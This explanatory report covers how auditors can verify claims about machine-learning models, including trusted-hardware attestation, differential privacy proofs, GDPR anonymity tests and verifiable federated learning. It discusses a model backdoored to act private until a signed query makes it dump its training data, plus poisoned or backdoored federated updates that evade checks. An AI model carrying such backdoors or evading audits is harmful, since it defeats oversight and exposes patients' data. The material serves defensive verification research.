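| What the auditor has to trust | The chip makers, their keys, the machine's physical security and the program | Standard cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |

Trusted hardware is also more flexible than zero-knowledge proofs. Duddu and colleagues say that Laminator can attest any property a programmer can express in Python, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires the calculation to be written in a special mathematical form.

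A zero-knowledge proof is just as convincing when the company owns the computer that produced it. For a small sepsis model, proving the test score would probably take less than an hour, so the regulator has little reason to rely on trusted hardware for that claim alone. Hardware is more useful when the claim is about the training of a large model, or when the company must not see the test cases.

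### What if the hardware fails?

Outside experts can check some of the chip maker's work. A review of Intel's TDX firmware by Google, for instance, found several new vulnerabilities.

Physical security is a bigger worry in certification than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer uses a TEE to keep data from a provider that has little to gain from attacking the hardware. In an audit, the company that wants to pass may own the server and could tamper with it in private for months. The regulator can't tell from the signed record where the server is, because attestation focuses on the software rather than the location (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026).

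PAL*M's threat model excludes physical tampering and side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as how long a calculation takes. Researchers have since broken the protections of current Intel and AMD hardware, and in some cases could forge attestations, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) and *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Using a protected GPU does not avoid the problem, because NVIDIA's attestation depends on the CPU's, according to SecurityWeek.

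In response to research from 2025, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this kind are outside what its protection covers (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel advises keeping servers in secure places and using cloud providers with independent physical security.

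A break of this kind also weakens existing certificates. The signature on an old record is still valid, but the regulator can no longer be sure that the record is genuine. Even a record dated before researchers published the weakness could be forged, because somebody else may have found it first.

The damage is manageable if an update can fix the flaw. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which machines install the update and auditors compare each machine's report with a signed reference. A certifier that has kept the original records can find the certificates from vulnerable versions and ask for the work to be repeated. Repeating a test of the sepsis model would take minutes, although the regulator would need new cases if the old ones might have leaked. Repeating the training could take weeks, and would be impossible if a hospital had deleted its records.

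If no update is coming for a flaw, a compromised machine may look fully up to date. The certifier then has to ask who had access to the server. If it stood in the company's building, the attestation is little stronger as evidence than the company's own test report. A record from an independent data centre that controls access is stronger evidence, provided the flaw can't be exploited remotely.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so the parties can choose which attestation to trust. A forger would have to break every system the regulator insists on, but breaking just one would be enough to leak the model and the test cases. A zero-knowledge proof of the score avoids that trade-off and would remain valid even if all the hardware failed.

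## Can it be shown that a model does not reveal the records it learned from?

A proof or attestation of training can show the regulator which records went into a model, but not whether somebody could extract them. In the European Union, if nobody can realistically obtain personal data about the training patients from the sepsis model, the model is anonymous and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to it. The company can then sell copies much as it would any other software. Otherwise, each copy counts as patients' data, even though it contains only weights. In both cases, the GDPR applies to the blood results that hospitals later feed into the model.

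### The legal test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of each of these events is insignificant for every person in the training data:

- Somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model.
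- Somebody obtains the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

An authority has to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract training records from the model. Someone may obtain the weights, so a filter that blocks suspicious queries is not enough by itself. A tool that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than a model that anyone can download.

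Authorities decide case by case, and the EDPB lists the evidence they should weigh:

| Evidence | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Steps to avoid collecting personal data the model doesn't need |
| Data preparation | Pseudonyms, filtering and smaller amounts of personal data |
| Training method | Measures against overfitting, and protections such as differential privacy |
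| Output controls | Measures that make queries less likely to return training data |
| Audits of the design | Code reviews, and an analysis of why the protections should work |
| Attack tests | How many tests the developer ran, how good they were and which attacks they covered |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to weights |

None of this is conclusive on its own. The EDPB stresses that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The company also has the burden of proof. If its documents don't let the authority confirm that the protections work, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the authority hasn't extracted any records from the model.

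### Anonymous for whom?

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. In one example, a hospital gives an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that identify nobody by themselves. Whether the excerpts are anonymous for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If it were working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify them would count instead.

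A distant hospital that buys the sepsis model may have no way to connect it to any training patient, but one of the five original hospitals may be able to because it still holds its own records. This difference matters to the company because the model can count as personal data for the company too if the company is likely to pass it to someone who could identify patients. A licence that forbids attacks on the model can only supplement technical protection, and the EDPB warns against arguing that a buyer has no motive to attack it.

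Anonymity can also be lost over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks easier and recommends that holders reassess their data periodically, so a certificate of anonymity should have a review date.

The draft treats data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. The draft discusses AI models briefly, under inference. A model may fail this criterion if someone can prompt it with a few facts about a patient and learn something new about her.

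A model reveals a patient's record only if what an attacker infers about the patient depends on that record. One way to check is to train the model twice, with and without the record, and see whether the same inference works both times. For example, a sepsis model may give a high risk to 80-year-olds with high lactate. That applies to Maria, who is 80, whether or not the hospitals used her record, so it doesn't reveal her record. The model does reveal her lactate level if an attacker can work it out only from the version trained with her record.

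The draft has no section on federated learning, so the hospitals would have to apply the general rules to both the updates they send and the finished model. The rules may still change. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) reported parallel EU talks about the concept of personal data.

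### Putting a number on one record's influence

Differential privacy makes the same comparison with and without a record, but measures the difference. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that uses random numbers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

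Suppose S is the set of models that would convince an attacker that Maria's record was in the data, and training without her record produces a model in S 1% of the time. With her record and ε = 0.55, this can happen at most 1.73% of the time. With ε = 3 the limit is 20%, and with ε = 5 it is above 100%, so the inequality no longer gives any protection in this example. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, often around 1 in 100,000.

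The guarantee holds against every attacker, regardless of their knowledge or computing power. It doesn't stop the model from learning that high lactate is associated with sepsis, since that pattern doesn't depend on any single record.

The standard way to train a neural network like this is private gradient descent, known as DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. **Clip.** The developer computes a gradient g for each record and shrinks it if it is longer than a limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖).
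2. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divides by the number of records in the batch.
3. **Account.** It keeps a running total of the privacy that the steps have used up.

For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so with C = 1 it shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays the same. The two add up to (0.9, 1.2). With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 0.4), which gives (0.2, 1.6), and dividing by 2 gives (0.1, 0.8). Without noise, the average would have been (0.45, 0.6), so the noise changes the result a lot in a batch of two records. In a batch of 4,000, noise of the same size would matter much less, which is why private training works better on large datasets.

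The simplest method adds up the ε values of the training steps, so 100 steps at 0.01 each give a total of at most 1. Tighter methods calculate a smaller total when each batch is drawn at random, because an attacker then doesn't know which steps used Maria's record.

Noise makes the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to cheat. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, list ways to cheat, such as leaving out the clipping, shrinking or reusing the noise, or protecting only some of the steps. They also cite a report that one component of Apple's privacy system was running with differential privacy switched off.

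### Proving that the training was private

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a zero-knowledge proof that a developer ran private gradient descent correctly. The proof covers the training, the noise and the random choice of batches.

It is hard to prove that noise was generated properly. The developer must not choose the noise, because it could choose zeros, and the auditor must not know the noise, because it could then subtract it from the model. A standard solution is for both to contribute randomness. The developer commits to a secret string of random bits, the auditor replies with its own string, and the developer flips each of its bits wherever the auditor's bit is 1. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose its string at random, and only the developer knows the result.

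Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours to train and certify a model with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This is a strong privacy guarantee, but 100 hours is a long time for a small model.

Proofs of private gradient descent are slow because the guarantee depends on every step. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a training method whose guarantee depends only on the end point. The method works for convex problems such as logistic regression, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. A penalty (the "regularization") pulls the weights towards a fixed point and curves the bowl more sharply, so one record can shift the bottom only slightly.

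The shift is easy to calculate for a model with one weight. Say that no record's loss has a slope steeper than L, and that the penalty makes the total slope rise by at least λ for each unit of weight. Replacing one of n records changes the average slope by at most 2L/n, so the bottom moves by at most

2L / (nλ)

With n = 1,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.02. Training won't reach the exact minimum, but if the slope where it stops is at most 0.001, the model is within 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 of the minimum. Two models whose data differ in one record are therefore at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 apart, and the developer adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size.

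The auditor needs a proof that the slope at that point is close to zero, which requires computing one gradient per record, and a proof that the developer added the right noise. It doesn't need to know how the developer reached that point.

The full method works in phases. The first uses half of the records, the next a quarter, and so on. Each phase has a stronger penalty and less noise than the one before, so the last phase adds little error. Each record belongs to one phase, so the total stays at one gradient per record. In the earlier algorithm that Bell and colleagues adapted, the auditor would have had to check that no phase used another phase's records, which is hard to prove. Bell and colleagues instead require a flatter end point, and prove that the model is then private even if a phase did use records from another.

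For MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the proof took about 3 hours on a laptop. Bell and colleagues put the older approach at about 100 hours on the same data. The older approach had to check 225,280 gradients (4,096 × 55), so checking only 60,000 in the new proof explains less than a fourfold speedup. Much of the remaining speedup comes from checking far fewer noise values, though the hardware also differed.

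The time needed to check each record grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. If that holds for small models, checking a logistic regression trained on 30 blood values from 60,000 patients would take six or seven minutes.

The method can't certify deep networks because they are not convex, although a developer could use it to train just the last layer of a network on private data. The timed version convinces only the auditor who takes part, even though the design allows for proofs that anyone can check. A developer that trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the best one also leaks a little information about the data through that choice, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to verify private tuning efficiently.

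For larger models, Ge and colleagues use trusted hardware. An ordinary GPU computes and clips the gradients, while a trusted execution environment on the main processor keeps the weights, adds the noise and recomputes randomly chosen parts of the GPU's work. On language-model tasks, this took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than private training without checks. Running everything in the trusted environment took eight to nine times as long.

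The weak point is the GPU, which could return forged gradients that steer the model towards a copy trained without noise. In tests of three such attacks, forging fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable extra leakage. By the detection formula for replayed steps, rechecking about 6% of steps would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 forged steps. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have tried every attack, and a developer trying to leak one patient's record rather than gain accuracy might need to forge fewer steps.

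### Ten copies of the same patient

All these proofs take the dataset as given, and the developer chooses it. Forged training data can get a bad model through an accuracy audit, and Luck and colleagues show that a developer can also undermine a valid proof of private training by including copies of the record it wants to expose in the dataset.

Clipping limits the influence of each copy of the patient's record separately. Removing all ten copies takes ten single-record changes, each of which can multiply a probability by up to e^0.55, or about 1.73. Together they can multiply it by up to e^5.5, or about 245, so the proof is still correct but no longer protects the patient.

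This can happen without any fraud. If Maria had ten blood tests last year, she may have ten records, and if she was treated at two of the five hospitals, each may not know about the other's records. A certificate therefore has to state whether ε applies to a single record or to all of a patient's records. To protect patients, the developer can combine all of a patient's records into one gradient before clipping, but it first has to know which records belong to the same patient.

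Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a personal key. The developer would then prove that every training record carries a different person's signature, which would rule out copies. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it stops other forgeries, to future work. Few patients have signing keys, so in practice the hospitals would probably have to sign for them. Hospital signatures would stop the company from adding copies, but they wouldn't stop a hospital from doing so or catch a patient who appears at two hospitals.

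### What can an outside test show?

An auditor can also attack the finished model. In the simplest membership inference test, the auditor measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of records outside the training data it flags.

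These rates put a lower limit on ε. If S is the set of outcomes in which the test flags Maria's record, the definition of differential privacy becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A test that identifies 30% of the training records with a 1% false alarm rate shows that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a certificate of ε = 1 would be wrong. A test that identifies only 2% at the same false alarm rate shows that ε is at least 0.7. The true value could be 0.7 or 70, because a better test might have identified far more.

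Sampling error weakens the result further. If the auditor tried 1,000 members and 1,000 other records, the 95% limits are about 27.6% (lower) for the TPR and 1.7% (upper) for the FPR, which lowers the bound from 3.4 to 2.8. Strictly, the two rates are defined over many training runs with and without the same record. Shamsabadi and colleagues list the computation required among the drawbacks of such audits, along with the need to show the auditor some of the data and intermediate versions of the model to get a tighter bound.

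The results of auditing a language model depend heavily on the attack used. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, planted test records called canaries in the data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. With an older canary design, the test caught 4.2% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, which implies an ε of at least 1.4. With a better design, it caught 49.6% at the same rate, which implies an ε of at least 3.9. An auditor who had only the older canaries would have thought the training much safer than it was. For a model trained privately with ε = 4, their audit gave a lower bound of only about 1.

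A dishonest developer can defeat any audit that relies on queries alone. Bell and colleagues extend the result on undetectable backdoors to privacy. They describe a service that behaves like a private model until it receives a query with a valid secret signature, and then returns the entire training dataset. An outside test can therefore disprove a privacy claim but never prove it.

### Can the same test prove that a record was used?

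Patients and authors may also want to run membership inference, to show that a developer used their data without permission. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024), whose paper the EDPB cites, argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the test's false positive rate can't be established in practice. To convince a court, Maria would have to show that the test rarely flags her record when the model hasn't seen it. That requires a version of the model trained without her record, which is too expensive to make for a large language model.

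Testing other people's records instead doesn't solve the problem, because if Maria's blood results are typical, the model will have a low loss on them even if it wasn't trained on them. Researchers have often compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with later texts, but a test can tell those apart by their dates and topics without detecting membership.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence. One is extraction, where the model reproduces a passage so long and specific that a chance match is very unlikely. The other is a canary, a fake record chosen at random and planted in the data. A hospital could write 1,000 equally plausible fake records, add one at random to its data, and later test which of the 1,000 the model most appears to have been trained on. If the model was not trained on the hospital's data, the test has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the added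 record.

The argument is weaker for small models. If retraining the sepsis model takes minutes, the hospitals can train it many times without Maria's record and measure the false positive rate directly.

Good privacy protection also makes it harder to prove that a record was used. With ε = 0.55, a test with a 0.1% false alarm rate can catch at most 0.17% of members, so it would almost never detect a canary. A patient who refused consent would then have to rely on a proof of training that shows her record was not on the committed list.

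### Where the law and the mathematics differ

| | EDPB's test | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The likelihood that someone obtains a person's data | How far one record can change the likelihood of any outcome |
| Attackers | Anyone relevant, using means they are reasonably likely to use | Everyone, with any knowledge and any amount of computing |
| Who or what it protects | Each person | Each record, unless the developer groups records by person |
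| Pass mark | "Insignificant", with no number | Whatever ε and δ the developer chooses |
| Over time | A model can fail later, as attacks improve | The guarantee stays the same |

A model could pass the legal test without differential privacy. For example, a logistic regression with 30 weights has little room to store anything about 60,000 individual patients, and an authority might accept that as evidence, along with good attack tests.

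A certificate with a high ε can limit extraction well while giving almost no protection against membership tests. Suppose ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and an attacker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a patient's full set of blood results if her record were not in the data. Including her record could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 77,000, with most of the increase coming from δ. But the certificate would still allow a membership test with a 1% false alarm rate to catch nearly every member.

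How much a membership test reveals also depends on what the attacker already knows. The earlier test catches 30% of members with 1% false alarms. If half of the people the attacker tries were in the training data, 97% of those the test flags were in it. If only 1 in 100 were, 23% of those flagged were in it. The harm also depends on what membership reveals. If the hospitals had trained the model only on sepsis patients, membership would reveal a diagnosis, but here it reveals only that someone had a blood test at one of five hospitals. The EDPB's approach takes account of such differences, but ε is the same in every case.

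A certifier should state ε and δ, whether the privacy guarantee applies to each record or each patient, and who vouches for the data. It should be more cautious about calling a model "anonymous", because anonymity depends on who will hold the model and what else they know.

Another measure, PAC privacy, comes closer to the wording of the legal test. It limits the probability that an attacker can reconstruct the hidden data closely enough to count as a success. In *PAC to the Future*, Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) built zero-knowledge proofs for two simple machine-learning methods and for database statistics. The proofs show that a developer calculated and added the noise that PAC privacy requires. However, the limit is an average over data drawn from an assumed distribution. A patient with very unusual blood results could face a higher risk than the average, and the EDPB wants the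 risk to be insignificant for her too.

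## How can institutions that train together prove they followed the agreed procedure?

A developer needs the training data to prove how it trained a model, but the sepsis company has never seen any. Each hospital sees its own records but not how the company combines the updates. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) point out in *PoCoFL* that nobody in federated learning observes the whole process. The claim that the model came from the five hospitals' records by the agreed procedure therefore depends on all six organisations, any of which can make it false.

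A hospital could:

- skip the step that removes patients' names
- train on a tenth of its records to save computing time
- resend an old update, or random numbers, instead of training at all
- send an update that makes the model worse or plants a backdoor

The company could:

- leave out one hospital's update, replace it or add an invented one
- give some hospitals more weight than agreed
- send one hospital a different version of the model, to learn more about its patients from the update that comes back

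*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) adds that participants can lie about the size of their datasets. This matters when the company weights updates by the number of records. If five hospitals have 10,000 records each, each counts for 20% of the average. If one claims 40,000, its share rises to 50%. That hospital might also earn more if the consortium pays members in proportion to their data, a method that Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) describe in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*.

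Huang and colleagues consider sabotage a lesser problem among hospitals and banks than among millions of phones, because an attacker is less likely to control an established institution. They cite experiments in which poisoned updates did little harm in this setting. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *Sok*, a review of verifiable federated learning between institutions, agree that such participants have reputations to lose. They still advise against protocols that assume good behaviour, because a protocol that resists cheating also removes the temptation to cheat. Institutions can also break the procedure by accident. For example, a hospital might set up the name-removal step wrongly and never notice.

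### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Updates can expose information about patients, so the hospitals may not want the company to see them. Secure aggregation lets the company learn only the total of the updates. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have the updates 4, 7 and 1 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 3, A and C on 4, and B and C on 1.

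| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +3 + 4 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −3 + 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −4 − 1 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is still 12. Real masks come from a range that wraps around, so a masked value of 11 could stand for any update.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the company gets 11 + 5 = 16 instead of 4 + 7 = 11, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. Many protocols therefore give the hospitals shares of one another's secrets, so that enough of the remaining hospitals can together reconstruct the missing masks. The protection is also limited in small groups, because if A and B both tell the company their updates, it can work out that C's was 12 − 4 − 7 = 1.

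The masks that protect patients' data also hide misconduct. Suppose hospital C sends a harmful update of 51 instead of 1. Its masked number is 46, which looks as random as −4 would have. The company may notice that a total of 62 is odd, but it can't tell which hospital caused it. Likewise, if the company announces a total of 20, none of the hospitals can tell that the real total was 12.

### Proving that an update stays within bounds

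One remedy is for each hospital to prove that its hidden update is not too large. The hospital commits to the update and proves in zero knowledge both that the masked numbers it sent contain the committed update and that the update's length is below an agreed limit.

For example, the update (3, 4) has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25. If the length limit is 6, the hospital has to show that 36 − 25 = 11 is not negative. It writes 11 in binary as 1011, commits to each digit b, and proves that b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. Four such digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 15, so they can't represent a negative number, which would wrap around to a very large one.

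Such proofs can be quick. In one of George and colleagues' prototypes, the hospitals encrypt their updates instead of masking them, and three separate servers must cooperate to decrypt the total. Encrypting an update and proving it is within the limit took about 2.5 seconds for a small model that recognises handwritten digits.

The limit caps the damage per round. With five equally weighted hospitals and a limit of 1, one hospital can move the average by at most 0.2 per round. Over 100 rounds, those shifts can total 20 unless the other hospitals' updates offset them. George and colleagues also note that harmful updates can stay within the limit. A backdoor may need only small changes to the weights.

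One proposal is to check what each update does. Each hospital commits to its records, then proves that the updated model's loss on those records is below an agreed limit. The same proof shows that the hospital committed as many records as it claims, so a hospital with 10,000 records can't claim the weight of 40,000 unless it fabricates the other 30,000.

George and colleagues tested this rule by training a digit classifier with 100 participants for 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, 20% of the participants sent a model that answered "0" to everything. The final accuracy was 49.4% when the company rejected updates that broke the rule, and 33.1% when it accepted all updates. These runs applied the rule without generating proofs. George and colleagues measured the overhead of the proofs separately, with five participants.

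| What the hospital proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Company's time for the aggregation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updated model has a low enough loss on the committed records | 80 s | 0.9 s | 121 s |
| The updated model stays close to what it learned from earlier tasks | 542 s | 3.9 s | 569 s |
| The shared update follows the agreed method for adapting the model to local patients | 640 s | 3.9 s | 524 s |
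| The encrypted update is within the length limit | 2.5 s | 7.3 s for the whole round | 31 s |

The last row uses a different kind of proof, so its times aren't directly comparable with the others. The first three rows cover only two to four images per proof. A hospital would need much longer to prove the loss on thousands of records, although a blood test has far fewer numbers than an image.

A hospital can satisfy the loss rule without doing any training. Late in the process, the shared model may already have a low loss on the hospital's records, so an update of all zeros would pass. A backdoored model that does well on ordinary patients would pass too. The loss prototype also makes each update public, which gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

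### Proving that the coordinator added correctly

The hospitals can check the company's total by combining commitments to their own numbers. As a simplified example, let the commitment to x be 2ˣ. A, B and C publish 2⁴ = 16, 2⁷ = 128 and 2¹ = 2. Anyone can multiply these to get 4,096, which is 2¹², so the total must be 12. If the company leaves out C and announces 11, the check fails, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Real commitments add a random factor and use enormous numbers that wrap around, so nobody can work backwards from a commitment to the number it hides.

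This is one of four families of technique in Korneev and Ramon's review.

| Family | How it works | What it can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant aggregation | Hospitals attach an extra value to each update, such as a signature, and the company combines those too | The total | More work for the company, and some versions accept old updates |
| Combinable hashes or commitments | Hospitals combine one another's commitments and compare the result with the total | The total | Each hospital has to process every weight |
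| Data embedding | Hospitals hide a check value in their data and look for the right result in what comes back | Mainly the total | Larger messages or more preparation |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever does a calculation proves that it was correct | Any calculation, including local training | Slow to produce |

Hospitals can check commitments with less computation by checking many rounds at once. A hospital multiplies each round's total by a random number, adds up the results and compares the sum with the matching combination of commitments. A false total in any round would almost certainly make this check fail.

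Korneev and Ramon warn that some schemes show only that every number in the total came with a valid signature from a hospital. Under such a scheme, the company could replace C's new update with one that C signed last month. To prevent this, each signature has to cover the round number as well as the update.

A correct total can still include a harmful update. Companies usually defend against this by comparing the updates and discarding outliers, but a company could also discard the update of a hospital it dislikes and call it an outlier. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires the company to prove it applied the agreed exclusion rule.

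Their rule compares the directions of the hospitals' updates. Suppose five hospitals train a model with two weights. Each hospital scales its update to length 1 and sends it along with the original length, and the company checks that the scaled update has length 1. Four hospitals send (0.6, 0.8) and the fifth sends (0.8, −0.6). The sum is (3.2, 2.6), which has length 4.12. The cosine similarity between an update and the sum is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 0.97 for each of the first four hospitals and 0.24 for the fifth, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the fifth. The company then restores the remaining four updates to their original lengths and averages them.

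The hospitals publish commitments to the scaled updates and their original lengths on a board that nobody can delete from. The company proves that it calculated every similarity correctly, applied the threshold and averaged the remaining updates. The auditor checks that the proof covers every valid commitment posted before the deadline, so the company can't quietly ignore a hospital. George and colleagues' proof lacks this last protection. It shows that the company correctly processed the updates on its list, but not that the list included every update. George and colleagues suggest adding the same kind of public log to fix this.

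In tests with 20 to 30 participants and six kinds of attack, the method lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without attacks. An earlier method by some of the same researchers lost 1.8 points, but it uses calculations that are impractical to prove. At the scale tested, each proof takes minutes and hundreds of megabytes, so a run of 100 rounds would produce tens of gigabytes if every round needed one.

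An honest update can also be unusual. If the fifth hospital treats mostly children, its honest updates may point in a different direction from the others, and the rule would exclude what the model could learn from patients the other four lack. The hospital wouldn't find out, because the protocol hides which updates the company excluded, even from the hospitals that sent them. This keeps attackers from adjusting their updates until they just pass. A consortium that includes a children's hospital should probably test the threshold on honest updates before adopting it.

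The company also has to see every update, which rules out secure aggregation. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left that problem aside. A program that compares hidden numbers can't take shortcuts that depend on the numbers, because the shortcuts would reveal something about them, so even a simple comparison or sort takes a lot of computation.

### Proving that each hospital trained as agreed

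A hospital could prove its whole local training in zero knowledge, as a single developer can. It would prove that it started from the current shared model, ran the agreed steps on its committed records and sent the resulting update. That would rule out free-riding and fabricated updates. Korneev and Ramon describe systems that do this for linear regression, naive Bayes (a simple method based on probabilities) and a basic neural network. In the linear regression system, each participant commits to its dataset when it joins, and every later proof refers to that commitment, so the participant can't switch to bad data for a single round.

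Proving every step is realistic for a small model of blood results. For a larger network, each hospital would need a proving time like Kaizen's 15 minutes per training step. A hospital that wants to be sure of the result also has to check the other four hospitals' proofs in every round. Korneev and Ramon therefore recommend proof systems in which checking time barely grows with the size of the calculation, even if producing the proof takes longer.

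Random checks reduce the work of verification. Zhang and Yu describe TrustFL, in which participants train inside trusted hardware and the coordinator checks only some of them in each round. A participant must state which rounds it has completed before it learns whether it will be checked, so it can't do the work only for the checks. The protocol also fixes in advance which records each participant uses in each round, and the selection changes every time, which exposes anyone who resends an old update.

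When Korneev and Ramon wrote their review, no protocol fully checked both the participants and the coordinator, and none withstood a participant that helps the coordinator cheat. In a protocol called VerSA, for example, all participants check the total with the same secret numbers, so a single hospital could give the company those numbers and the company could forge a total that passes. VerSA's designers cite a theorem that rules out protection against such collusion in certain settings. Korneev and Ramon reply that the theorem may not apply here, because it assumes that participants can't exchange messages with one another, and hospitals can.

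Newer protocols have narrowed these gaps. George and colleagues' protocol checks both sides, but only for the properties the consortium has chosen, and it assumes that hospitals and the company don't collude. Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol can tolerate collusion if each hospital also proves that its update has the right form. They estimated the overhead of that extra proof but left it out of their main experiments.

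### A signed record for every step

Trusted hardware can check the hospitals and the company together, with much lower overhead. In earlier systems, each hospital trains inside a trusted execution environment, and the company checks the environment's attestation when the hospital connects. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this check proves little about the finished model.

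One limitation of hardware attestation is that it describes the program loaded at the start and usually doesn't cover the dataset. If a hospital skips the cleaning step in round 40, or changes its records between rounds, the attestation from the first day looks the same.

The other reason is that these systems depend on secrets. After checking the attestation, the company trusts whatever arrives over the encrypted connection, because only the protected program should know the connection's key. But the hospital owns the machine, and if the hospital can read the key through a side channel, it can send any update and the company will believe the protected program sent it.

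Guo and colleagues replace these environments with *exclaves*, which protect a program from interference but don't try to keep its data secret. The owner can read everything in an exclave's memory but can't forge anything. The only secret is the key that signs attestations, which stays in a separate security processor that never exposes it to software. This suits federated learning well because a hospital that reads its own exclave sees only its own patients' data and a model it already has.

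An exclave signs a record each time it finishes a task. The record contains hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs, so the records link up like the attestations for a tuned model. With shortened hashes, one round at hospital A might leave this trail:

1. The cleaning program turns the raw records (3c) into cleaned records (a1). This happens once, before training.
2. The training program takes the shared model (70) and the cleaned records (a1), and produces an update (5e).
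3. The privacy program adds noise to the update (5e) and produces a noisy one (9b).
4. The company's aggregation program takes 9b and the other four hospitals' noisy updates, and produces an average (d4).
5. Another program at the company turns the average (d4) into the next shared model (c2), which every hospital's training program should take as input in the next round.

The auditor's software checks the signatures and links two records whenever the output of one is an input to the other. The auditor then compares the resulting graph, which leads from the final model back to every hospital's data, with the graph that honest training would produce.

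| Misconduct | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes a program | A program hash that is not on the approved list |
| Somebody alters an update on its way to the company | An input that matches no earlier output |
| A hospital skips the noise | A line straight from training to aggregation |
| A hospital trains on uncleaned records | A dataset hash that the cleaning program never produced |
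| A hospital changes its records during training | A dataset hash that differs between rounds |
| The company drops a hospital's update | A missing line into the aggregation record |
| The company sends one hospital a different model | Training records from the same round with different model hashes |

If a participant withholds a record, the omission shows up as a gap in the graph. The guarantee holds no matter how many participants cheat or collude, whereas the direction test works only if at least half of them are honest.

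A record, as Guo and colleagues define it, shows that the program produced this output from these inputs at least once. So if a program uses random numbers, a hospital could run it ten times and submit the result it likes best, unless the consortium fixes the random numbers in advance or requires the records of every run.

Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants and six models, the largest of which was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Compared with unprotected machines, training throughput fell by 11% for a very small image network and by less than 10% for the five larger models. Running the same training in ordinary protected virtual machines, without the records, reduced throughput by up to 4% for the larger models and 7% for the small one. A cleaning step that removed abusive text took each participant 257 seconds, or about 2% of the training time for GPT-2.

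The audit is fast. Checking artificially generated records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds and building the graph took 19 seconds. The records took up 162 megabytes. Auditing the five hospitals' records from 100 rounds would take well under a second.

No current processor fully supports exclaves. On AMD's server chips, a protected virtual machine proves its identity to the security processor with a secret key stored in the virtual machine's own memory, where a side channel might expose the key. An exclave would instead use a page of memory that only it and the security processor can reach, but only AMD can make the firmware change this requires. The prototype instead uses a virtual security chip, which is software in a more privileged part of the same virtual machine. Guo and colleagues describe its guarantees as slightly weaker than those of the full design.

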